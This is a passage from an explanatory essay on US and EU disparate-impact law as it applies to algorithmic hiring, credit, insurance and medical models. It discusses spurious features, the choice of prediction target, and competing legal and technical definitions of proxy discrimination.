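Together these changes bring the statutory defence close to rational-basis review. An employer would still have to offer its own reason, while a judge reviewing a law may supply one for the legislature. But almost any working model would pass, because using a feature that improves the prediction of job performance is plausibly job-related, however small the improvement and however large the racial gap.

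This reading is difficult to reconcile with *Griggs*. Duke Power said its requirements would raise the general quality of its workforce, which is plausible, and a diploma is among the requirements the Office now presumes to be job-related. The Office replies that the facts of *Griggs* carried a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced the new test on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair point about the company, but the Supreme Court decided the case on the basis that there was no such intent.

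Later law also supports a demanding test. In *Washington v. Davis*, the Court held that unequal effects alone do not violate the Constitution, but it described Title VII as involving "a more probing judicial review". In *Wards Cove*, the Court favoured employers but still required a practice to serve the employer's goals "in a significant way" and warned that an insubstantial justification would not be enough. Congress thought that decision too generous to employers. In the 1991 Act, it moved the burden of persuasion to the employer and stated that it was codifying "business necessity" as the Court had understood the term before *Wards Cove*. The resulting test is therefore unlikely to be easier to meet than the one in *Wards Cove*.

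Recent cases give the Office firmer support. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but warned that liability based only on a statistical gap would raise "serious constitutional questions". It told judges to let defendants explain their policies and to strike down only "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers". *Callais* shows that the present Court is willing to narrow a civil-rights statute that judges had read broadly for decades.

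### Does anyone have to follow the opinion?

Federal agencies have acted on the opinion, but courts don't have to follow it. The law firm Husch Blackwell, in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), advises employers that such a memorandum doesn't amend Title VII or override Supreme Court precedent, and that workers and state agencies can still sue. An employer that stops validating its tests because federal policy has changed could therefore lose to a private plaintiff under the old standard.

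The EEOC has been withdrawing its guidance in stages. On 30 June it rescinded two documents, both nearly 40 years old, that explained when employers could adopt affirmative action plans. On 28 October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, but said employers need not drop lawful practices they had adopted in response. The OPM, the federal government's personnel office, deleted references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations, citing the June opinion. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC next planned to rescind its part of the Guidelines through a final rule to be published in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027. Other agencies' interpretations would remain.

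On 1 July, a group of former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal, which Husch Blackwell summarizes. They note that since 1964 Title VII has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, which describes an effect rather than a motive. The Office relies on Justice Scalia's concurrence in the New Haven case, which no other justice joined. *Callais* concerned deliberate racial line-drawing by a state, which is a different problem from an employer's test. The former officials also call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check automated screening, and they think the opinion would let firms use unvalidated tools.

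The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson replied to the Office in an essay, whose abstract Legal Theory Blog posted in November in *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that the Office misdescribes the doctrine. They say the law does not require racial proportionality, because an employer with a large racial gap is not liable if its test is job-related, and that the Office offers no evidence that the law forces employers to discriminate. They also argue that Congress had ample power to enact the standard under its authority to regulate commerce and to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment.

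The missing evidence matters because the constitutional argument depends on a prediction about how employers will behave. New Haven discarded its test results because it feared liability, but one example doesn't show how often employers do that or how often they find a better test instead. Until the Supreme Court takes a case, lower courts remain bound by its existing decisions.

### A billion rejected applications

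*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading test of how these rules apply to hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023. He alleged that employers using its platform had rejected him for more than 100 positions, often within minutes (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday would not have been his employer, so he argued that it acted as the employers' agent, a theory Judge Rita Lin allowed to proceed in July 2024 (Law and the Workplace, 2025, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*).

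After two rounds of motions, Mobley's remaining claims were of disparate impact by race, age and disability. In May 2025 the judge provisionally let the age claims go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. She found that he had alleged one common policy, the use of Workday's system "to score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). According to court filings, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through the software in the relevant period.

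On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin refused to dismiss most of an expanded complaint against Workday, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She allowed claims under California's employment statute, even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. She also allowed one plaintiff to argue that the software infers disability from clues such as medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

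Workday denies wrongdoing and says, in a statement Sellers quotes, that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". This describes the inputs, but the plaintiffs object to what those inputs reveal. A gap in someone's employment history is part of their career record and can also be a sign of illness, so the statement and the allegation could both be true.

The plaintiffs won't easily find out what Workday knows about its own tools. In May a magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege protects the company's bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). In July Judge Lin refused to let Workday appeal early against her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age-discrimination statute (Law360,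 *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

The June opinion applies to only part of this case. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly excluded age because the Constitution does not treat it as a suspect trait. Employers already have less to prove under the age statute than under Title VII. They win if they relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even if they did not adopt a less harmful alternative. The claims under California law don't depend on how federal officials read Title VII.

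### Loans, homes and premiums

The federal government has retreated further in credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected attributes and does not mention effects. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* records that, from 1977, the Act's regulation stated that Congress had intended an "effects test". On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule, effective 21 July, providing that the Act creates no disparate-impact liability. The law firm Venable reported in *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) that the CFPB had already stopped using the doctrine in supervision and enforcement.

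The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations challenged the rule in Washington on 27 May, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, before community groups filed their lawsuit in October. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact. Since 2024 judges have had to interpret statutes without deferring to agencies, so neither the old regulation nor the new one settles the question.

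Plaintiffs have a more secure disparate-impact claim under housing law because the Supreme Court recognized it in *Inclusive Communities*. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) proposed in January to delete its disparate-impact rules, but Kelly (2026), in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, advises housing providers that the liability survives in case law. The Fair Housing Act also covers home financing, so a bank could face a disparate-impact claim over a model that approves mortgages. The CFPB's rule would shield the same model if the bank used it for car loans.

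Some states have written rules for AI. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups, which would rule out the zip-code model in hiring. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, apply its employment law to automated decisions and make an employer's testing for bias relevant to a claim. New York City requires annual bias audits of some hiring tools. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

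States regulate most insurance, and their approach is nearly the reverse of *Manhart*. State laws typically forbid "unfairly discriminatory" premiums, meaning premiums that differ when expected costs don't, so insurers usually justify a difference by showing that it accurately reflects expected costs. Some statutes also prohibit particular features. Federal law bars health insurers from pricing individual and small-group policies by sex, and California has barred car insurers from using sex since 2019. Colorado went further in 2021 with a law on insurers' algorithms and outside data. It applies when a data source correlates with a protected attribute and leads to worse outcomes for the group than the source's reasonable correlation with insurance costs can explain. The insurer therefore has to justify the size of the gap in outcomes as well as its direction.

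### Two kinds of discrimination in Europe

European Union law is stricter about direct discrimination, its term for disparate treatment, than about indirect discrimination, its term for disparate impact. A good business reason does not excuse direct discrimination. The directives list a few exceptions, such as genuine occupational requirements, and are more permissive about age. A decision-maker can justify indirect discrimination by showing a legitimate aim and means that are "appropriate and necessary".

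The Court of Justice applied the stricter rule to insurance in *Test-Achats* (2011). A 2004 directive banned sex-based premiums but let member states keep them where accurate actuarial data showed sex to be a determining factor in the risk. After a Belgian consumer association challenged this exemption, the Court struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012, because it had no time limit and so could permanently defeat the directive's aim of equal treatment. The Court's reasoning was narrower than that of *Manhart*. It held the legislature to its own goal, without finding the statistics wrong or ruling on group predictions in general. Advocate General Kokott, who advised the Court, had gone further and criticized insurers for using sex as a convenient substitute for habits and circumstances that are harder to measure.

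After the ruling, the European Commission issued guidelines saying that insurers may still use features that correlate with sex, as long as these are risk factors in their own right. In the Commission's example, a car insurer may charge more for powerful engines even though men are more likely to drive them. A model that used engine size only as a proxy for sex would not meet this condition. To tell the two cases apart, a regulator would need to know whether engine size still predicts claims among drivers of the same sex.

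Location can raise the same issue. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had mounted its meters six to seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, and below two metres elsewhere, because it said residents tampered with them. The complaint came from a shopkeeper who was not Roma but could not read her meter either, and the Court of Justice let her rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination. If the company had chosen the practice because most residents were Roma, it had discriminated directly. If not, it had to show that no less harmful method would prevent tampering and that the harm to residents was not excessive. A European lender with the zip-code model would face similar questions, and would struggle to explain why it needed applicants' addresses when it already had their incomes.

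## Is predicting well reason enough to use a feature?

A lender that used the zip-code model would probably defend it by saying that zip code predicts default. Under rational-basis review, a government lender would need only a conceivable reason for the link, not proof of it. Machine learning has almost the opposite rule, because the developer must show that the model predicts well on cases held out from training but need not explain why a feature works.

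Either rule can admit a feature that people would reject once they knew what it was.

### A metal token in the corner

Researchers call a feature spurious if it predicts the outcome in the training data but not where people will use the model. Shortcut learning is a model's tendency to learn such features because they are easier to learn than the ones the developer intended. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) retell a well-known case in which an image classifier meant to distinguish wolves from huskies relied mainly on whether there was snow in the background. Held-out photographs from the same collection do not expose this kind of error, because the wolves in them stand in snow too.

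Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured the problem in medicine. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network in Indiana. They trained neural networks on some of these images to find signs of pneumonia and tested them on 34,257 others. They scored each model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it (0.5 for guessing).

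A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together scored 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Much of the higher score came from telling the hospitals apart. The records showed pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of NIH's, so Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the two sources' pneumonia cases but only 20% of their other images. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining the lungs, would score 0.861. Within each source, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the same model scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

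Zech and colleagues checked this explanation by building five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the two sources.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC at the same two sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
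| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the model scored on images from the hospitals it was trained on. The balanced model had the lowest score on those images and the highest in Indiana. The Indiana scores are rough, since only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the gap between the training hospitals and Indiana was statistically significant for all four unbalanced sets and absent for the balanced one.

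The networks could recognize a hospital in several ways. Technicians place a metal token on the patient to mark left and right, and its appearance differed between sites. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence. A separate network identified which of two Mount Sinai departments had taken a portable X-ray, with no errors in 6,254 images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates were 41.1% and 32.8%. A model trained only on one hospital's patients can therefore also use the source of an X-ray to predict pneumonia.

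### How asthma came to look protective

The X-ray models failed when used in a new place. A model can also fail at the hospital that supplied its data, once doctors start acting on its predictions.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s US project that tested ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. On one dataset, neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature one weight. A third system, less accurate than the networks, produced rules that people could read, including one that said asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

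Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than others in the data, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the treatment that kept their death rate low. The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct it, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight on asthma by hand.

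Twenty years later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. They used a model that adds up separate contributions:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve showing how one feature changes the risk, and each fᵢⱼ is a map for a pair of features. Anyone can plot these curves and maps. The model's AUC was about 0.86, slightly above that of logistic regression (0.84) and of random forests (0.85), a method that averages many decision trees and is much harder to read. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also scored chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, probably for similar reasons. The original project had not noticed either of these two patterns.

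A doctor can delete the asthma curve, but the model then assigns asthmatic patients an average risk, although their risk without hospital care is much higher. To redraw the curve, the doctor would need to know that untreated risk, which the data do not contain because hardly any of these patients went untreated. Withholding treatment to find out would be unethical.

Whether asthma is a legitimate feature depends on the decision the model is used for, as well as on the data. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) says the unedited model is good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

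### Relations that hold in every setting

Some researchers propose a stricter standard than accuracy on held-out cases. A feature qualifies only if P(Y = 1 | X = x) stays the same in every setting, such as a different hospital, year or region. The idea comes from the study of causes, because causal relations tend to hold when the setting changes and coincidental ones don't. The justices in *Craig v. Boren* did a rough check of this kind when they compared arrests with a roadside survey.

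In 2019 Arjovsky and colleagues turned the standard into a training method called invariant risk minimization. It takes data from several settings and penalizes a model if its internal features would need a different final step in each setting. They tested it on sorting pictures of handwritten digits into low and high. In training, the digit's colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the setting, and its shape matched only 75% of the time. In the test, colour matched only 10% of the time. An ordinarily trained network relied on colour and got 17% right. The new method got 67%, close to the 75% possible from shape alone.

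Results on more realistic data were disappointing. In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had helped to invent the method, compared it and its rivals with carefully tuned ordinary training on seven collections of images. None beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. In 2024 Nastl and Hardt tested 16 prediction tasks about people, in areas such as health, employment and education. Models that used every available feature predicted better than models restricted to plausible causes, in new settings as well as in the original ones. Many features that do not cause the outcome still help predict it in new settings, so discarding them all lowers accuracy overall.

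These results are evidence against using invariance to build models automatically, but not against testing a finished model somewhere new, which is how Zech and colleagues found the fault in theirs.

A relation can be stable across hospitals and still be the wrong one for a model to use. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which a model can learn to detect by looking for the chest tube used to treat it. Because doctors everywhere use these tubes, the model may do well at every hospital that tests it, then miss the untreated emergency patients it was meant to find. Similarly, if every hospital sends asthmatic patients to intensive care, the relation between asthma and a lower death rate holds at all of them. Even a rule that admits only causes would not clearly exclude asthma, because it did lower the death rate by prompting that treatment. To catch these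 problems, a test would have to cover settings where doctors treat patients differently, and such settings may not exist until someone deploys the model.

### When the target is wrong

In another medical case every feature worked as intended, and the fault lay in what the developer had asked the model to predict.

US health systems use algorithms to choose which patients with complex needs get extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a widely used one at a hospital with 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year from insurance claims, without race as an input. Patients in the top 3% of predicted costs qualified automatically for the extra care.

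The cost predictions were about equally good for both groups. Around the middle of the risk range, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers to reaching a doctor and less trust in the health system. Patients who get less care cost less, so an algorithm that predicts cost accurately will underrate their illness.

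The researchers then trained new models on the same kind of data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. (A better-known pair of figures from the study, 17.7% and 46.5%, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold.) The conditions model is less useful if the aim is to find expensive patients, because the patients it selected accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for those the cost model selected.

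Looking for spurious features would not have uncovered this, because past spending does predict future spending and may do so at every hospital in the country. Rational-basis review would not have helped either, because saving money is a legitimate aim and was one of the programme's aims. *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* (Swisher, 2026) describes a 2024 federal rule against discrimination through patient-care decision tools as a response to this problem, and notes that the rule does not explicitly address proxies.

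### Must anyone be able to say why?

In the medical cases, somebody eventually worked out why the feature predicted the outcome. Employers and lenders may have predictive features that nobody can explain. Selbst and Barocas mention a finding that employees who install their own web browser stay in their jobs longer. An executive at the company that found this suggested that such people make active choices, but that explanation may be only a guess.

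In *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, Grimmelmann and Westreich (2017) argue that an employer should have to supply the explanation. The paper is written as a mock judgment about a police force of talking animals. The force trains a hiring model on its personnel files, with species removed. The model's scores correlate with later performance, but it selects almost only carnivores. One of its inputs is the applicant's favourite pop song, and a certain choice adds 1.8 points to the score.

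A small version of the data shows why they are suspicious. Two herbivores performed at 50 and 150, and two carnivores at 100 and 200. The model gives both herbivores 100 and both carnivores 150. These scores are right on average for each group, and their correlation with performance is about 0.45, which many employers would welcome. But the scores contain no information beyond whether the animal eats meat, so the model may have reconstructed the deleted column and used nothing else.

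Under Grimmelmann and Westreich's rule, once a plaintiff has shown a disparate impact, the employer must show that the model's scores both correlate with performance and explain it. The police force could do this by showing that fast music makes officers exercise and that fitter officers catch more criminals. An employer whose model has no disparate impact doesn't have to explain the scores. Grimmelmann and Westreich put the burden on the employer because it has the data and the model, and because employers punished only for discrimination they knew about would have a reason not to look for it. The rule has a precedent in lending, where a federal bank regulator said in 1997 that it would accept a variable that was statistically related to repayment and had "an understandable relationship" to the applicant's creditworthiness.

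Selbst and Barocas reply that this confuses two complaints about models. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too many and too entangled for a person to follow, and nonintuitive if a person can follow the rules but cannot see why they should work. The browser rule is only one line long, but it is still nonintuitive. Tools that make models readable address only the first complaint. The asthma rule was an easy case because doctors knew enough to see that it was absurd. If the model had favoured patients with skin cancer, they might not have known whether the rule made sense.

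They also doubt that the lack of a story points to a protected attribute. Musical taste might track some harmless trait that nobody has measured. And people invent stories too easily. While writing about the wolves and huskies, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been in the snow, and either version would have sounded convincing. An employer with a good lawyer could meet the demand for a story the same way, and Swisher points out that it could say zip code predicts commuting time.

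The opposing view is that a validated prediction is enough. The Uniform Guidelines tend to support this view, since they generally accept a selection procedure whose scores have a statistically significant correlation with important parts of the job. Selbst and Barocas themselves note that a whole model can be clearly related to performance even if none of its features is. They also quote some evidence for the view, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's summary of studies in which people who could overrule a formula did worse than the formula alone. If employers had to drop every correlation they couldn't explain, they might rely instead on familiar hunches that predict less well.

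But a statistically significant feature may predict very little. With records on 10,000 employees, a correlation of 0.02 is significant, yet a score that weak accounts for only 0.04% of the variation in performance. Strong results can also mislead. The X-ray model, the asthma rule and the cost algorithm all did well on the data their developers would normally have used to validate them. Validation supports using a feature only for the population, target and decision it covered.

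Another check, measuring how well the score predicts within each group, would have caught two of these faults without requiring a story. The police model predicts nothing among herbivores alone, and the X-ray model lost much of its apparent skill within a single hospital. A model can pass this check and still rely partly on group membership, so the check is more useful for finding bad models than for confirming good ones.

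Asking for an explanation is most useful for finding out when a relation will stop holding. Once somebody asked why asthmatic patients survived and learned that they had received intensive care, it was obvious that the model could not be used to decide who received that care. An employer that cannot explain a correlation has no such warning, so the reasonable response is to test the model more often and in more places. Nobody could have found the fault in the cost target by examining the features one at a time. For faults like that, Selbst and Barocas have a better remedy, which is to make developers record why they chose the target, the data and the features.

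### Where the standards disagree

| Feature and what it predicts | Would rational-basis review allow it? | Does it predict on held-out data? | Does the relation hold in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital marker, for pneumonia | Probably | Yes | Not at a new hospital |
| Asthma, for survival | Probably | Yes | Not if the model decides who gets care |
| Past spending, for future spending | Yes | Yes | Probably, but the target is wrong for finding the sick |
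| Favourite song, for police work (invented) | If a judge can think of a reason | Yes | Unknown |
| Sex, for length of life | No, a stricter test applies | Yes | Yes |

The first two features would probably pass the constitutional test but fail the researchers' stricter one. To satisfy a judge, a state hospital would only need to point out that one site had more pneumonia, or that asthmatic patients survived more often.

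Sex is the opposite case. Women outlive men in almost every country and period with reliable records, and few relations in social data are as stable as this one between sex and lifespan. It would pass any test of invariance a researcher is likely to devise, but under *Manhart* an employer still may not use it.

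## When is a permitted feature a proxy for a forbidden one?

An employer may not use sex to predict how long its staff will live. But it could give a model their heights, first names and shopping habits, and the model might recover most of the information that sex would have provided. Many people would call those features proxies for sex. The label matters because people who use it usually demand that the feature be treated as though it were the protected attribute. Scholars and courts disagree about when the label applies.

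Most definitions of a proxy start from two conditions, which Tschantz calls capacity and use. A feature has capacity if someone could infer the protected attribute from it, at least roughly. The feature is used if it affects the model's decisions. These conditions are too weak on their own. In one of Tschantz's examples, a model uses a test for the sickle-cell gene variant to predict who will get sickle-cell anaemia. The test result correlates with race, but it would be odd to call this a use of race, because the test and the disease are much more closely related to each other than either is to race. Almost every feature correlates with race a little, so an auditor who required only capacity and use could accuse nearly every model of using a proxy for race.

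In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, the law professor Deborah Hellman (2025) tests stronger definitions on two invented cases. In the first, the law forbids a life insurer from using genetic information, and the insurer's model instead uses membership in a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. In the second, which she calls unintentional redlining, a bank's model has no data on race but uses zip code to predict repayment, and it rejects a disproportionate share of Black and Latino applicants. Both features look like proxies, but most definitions have trouble with at least one of them.

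### Predicting by way of the group

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, ask why the feature is useful. It is a proxy if its usefulness comes "at least in part" from its link to the protected group. To find out, an auditor adds the protected attribute to the model and sees whether the feature still predicts anything. Call the feature P, the protected attribute S and the outcome Y. In the clearest case,

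Pr(Y | P, S) = Pr(Y | S), although Pr(Y | P) ≠ Pr(Y)

so P predicts the outcome on its own but adds nothing once S is known.

In their version of the Facebook example, the group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts insurance claims because many members have relatives with these cancers. It would probably stop predicting claims if the insurer knew applicants' genes, but not if the insurer knew only their race. Membership is therefore a proxy for genes and not for race, even if most of the people who pay more for insurance are Black.

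Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, use causes to distinguish a proxy from a feature that is only correlated with a protected trait. If women drive more safely than men and more often work part-time, a car insurer's model that favours part-time workers is picking out women, so part-time work is a proxy for sex. If education widens people's vocabulary and weakens their religious belief, a hiring model that rewards a wide vocabulary will disadvantage religious applicants. But vocabulary predicts performance here because of education, so it is not a proxy for religion.

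Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, the support group is a proxy for genes. Hellman thinks the definition does not cover zip code in the redlining case, because zip code also tracks wealth and income and would still predict repayment among applicants of the same race. But she reads the definition as requiring that a feature predict *only* through the group, whereas Prince and Schwarcz wrote "at least in part". On their wording, zip code is a proxy if controlling for race removes any of its predictive power. The definition then covers the redlining case but becomes very broad, since in a segregated country controlling for race would slightly reduce the predictive power of a great many features.

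The degree to which a feature acts as a proxy is also hard to measure when it is highest. Auditors can compare the weight a model gives the feature with and without the protected attribute as an input. But Tschantz points out that if the feature and the attribute predict the outcome equally well, ridge regression, a common method, splits the weight evenly between them, and lasso, another common method, may drop either one. The auditor then can't tell from the weights which is a proxy for the other.

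### How much does the decision reveal?

Swisher would stop asking about individual features and measure the decisions instead. The measure is mutual information, which is the amount that one variable reveals about another:

I(S; D) = Σ Pr(s, d) · log₂ [Pr(s, d) / (Pr(s) · Pr(d))]

Here D is the decision, and the sum runs over every combination of group and decision. Suppose a hiring model recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. The probability that an applicant is white and recommended is 0.4, as is the probability that an applicant is Black and rejected. The other two combinations each have a probability of 0.1. If decisions were unrelated to race, all four probabilities would be 0.25. The sum is 2 × 0.4 × log₂(1.6) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.4), or about 0.278 bits. With two equal groups, the score ranges from 0 bits, when the decision gives no information about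 race, to 1 bit, when race can be inferred from the decision with certainty. The zip-code model from the invented town has the same approval rates, so it gets the same score.

Swisher proposes that lawmakers presume discrimination above a ceiling of, for example, 0.1 bits. An applicant would not need to work out which of a hundred inputs caused it. But any large enough gap in outcomes would exceed the ceiling, even one that came entirely from income, so the test measures disparate impact more than it identifies proxies.

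### Finding the part that stands in

Equal approval rates can also conceal a proxy. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes a bank that wants to lend only in white neighbourhoods without being caught. It approves applicants from white zip codes who are keen to borrow, and applicants from Black zip codes who show little interest and would probably decline the loan. If half of all applicants are keen, and interest is unrelated to race or zip code, the approval rate is 50% for every racial group and the mutual information between race and approval is zero.

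Datta and colleagues therefore examine the program itself. They split it into one part, p₁, and the rest, p₂, which takes the result of p₁ as an input. The model uses a proxy if some such part passes two tests:

- Association: d = 1 − [H(P | S) + H(S | P)] / H(P, S) ≥ ε
- Influence: ι = Pr[p₂(X, p₁(X)) ≠ p₂(X, p₁(X′))] > δ

P now stands for the result of p₁. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and H(P | S) is the uncertainty about P that remains once S is known. The association d is 1 if P and S determine each other and 0 if they are unrelated. The influence ι is how often a person's decision would change if their p₁ result were replaced with that of another person, X′, chosen at random. The auditor chooses the thresholds ε and δ. In the invented town's zip-code model, d is about 0.16 and ι is 0.5. The idle model contains the same zip code, but the zip code's influence is zero,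 so the model uses no proxy. In the masked bank, the part that checks for a Black zip code is associated with race and changes decisions, so it counts as a proxy.

A permitted feature is a proxy for a forbidden one only if each predicts the other. Tschantz illustrates this with a gym that has separate locker rooms for men and women. The room is a perfect proxy for its user's sex because either can be inferred from the other. The locker number is not a perfect proxy, because knowing someone's sex isn't enough to infer their number, even though the number is enough to infer their sex. A one-way test would be too broad, because almost any attribute can be inferred from a model's inputs taken together. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson apply a similar pair of conditions to linear regression in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*.

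Datta and colleagues also proved that no definition of proxy use based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements together. The definition must count a model as using race if it responds to race as an input, and must still do so if the model computes race from other inputs instead. Adding an input that the model ignores must not change whether it counts as using race. A model whose inputs are unrelated to race must not count as using it.

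A small example shows why these conflict. Suppose race is coded as 0 or 1, V is a fair coin toss recorded for each applicant, and U is 1 if V differs from race and 0 if they match. U alone carries no information about race, so a program that outputs U does not use race, even if it also receives V and ignores it. A second program compares U with V to recover race exactly, then compares race with V to get U again. This program reconstructs race and uses it, but always gives the same answer as the first. To tell them apart, an auditor has to see how each is built, which in a neural network means examining its activations.

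In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) found that a German credit dataset contained no single women borrowing to buy a car. A rule that approves single people who want a car loan would therefore make the same decision about every applicant in the data as a rule that approves single men who want one. Flipping the applicant's sex would change decisions only under the rule that mentions men. They prove that such a pair of rules exists whenever one feature makes the protected attribute certain in some circumstances.

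Kilbertus, Hardt and colleagues (2017) look for causes outside the model. For them a proxy is a feature that the protected attribute influences, directly or through other features, and that people choose to label as a proxy. A model discriminates by proxy if

Pr(Ŷ = y | do(P = p)) ≠ Pr(Ŷ = y | do(P = p′))

for some decision y and some values p and p′. Here Ŷ is the model's decision and "do" means setting P by intervention while letting its effects follow. Weerts and colleagues imagine a model for hiring programmers that gives almost no weight to applicants' degree subjects but a lot to their years of programming. Studying computer science gives people more years of programming. Changing the subject would therefore change the decision, and the subject could count as a proxy for gender although the model hardly looks at it.

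This definition covers zip code if race affects where people live, and the support group if a gene leads people to join. But in both cases it leaves the choice of label to somebody's judgement. It also misses some deliberate proxies. Tschantz mentions an employer that tries to avoid staff with high medical costs by asking applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health causes both the willingness and the low costs, but neither causes the other.

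### History and intention

In *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2025), as quoted by Hellman, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson defines a feature as a proxy if it picks out the people it does because of a chain of causes that began with discrimination against the protected group. Zip code qualifies in the redlining case because discrimination helped to segregate American cities. The support group probably doesn't, because people with a genetic disease would seek each other's company even if nobody had ever mistreated them.

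Under Johnson's definition, a feature can be a proxy for a protected attribute without correlating with it today. Suppose a lender still avoids certain streets because an earlier lender marked them as Black, although people of every race now live there in equal proportions. The streets could remain a proxy for race, even though every statistical test would give a score of zero.

The Supreme Court's test in *Feeney* was whether officials chose a rule because of its effect on the group. Neither of Hellman's cases involves such a choice, so neither feature would be a proxy under this test. In July 2025, the US Attorney General applied a similar test to universities and other recipients of federal money. She wrote in a memorandum, which Hellman quotes, that neutral criteria acting as proxies break federal law if "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people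 by a protected trait. Her examples include "lived experience" and geographic targeting. The memorandum would cover a university that favours applicants whose parents did not attend college in order to admit more Black students, but not a bank whose model found zip code on its own.

The memorandum also goes beyond *Feeney*, in which the Court required intention for a finding of discrimination. Hellman notes that it remains unclear whether intention is sufficient.

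| Definition | Is the support group a proxy for genes? | Is zip code a proxy for race? |
|---|---|---|
| Prince and Schwarcz | Yes | In part |
| Swisher | Depends on the ceiling and how many carriers join | If the gap in approvals is large |
| Datta and colleagues | Only with a very low influence threshold, as few people join | If it tracks race closely enough |
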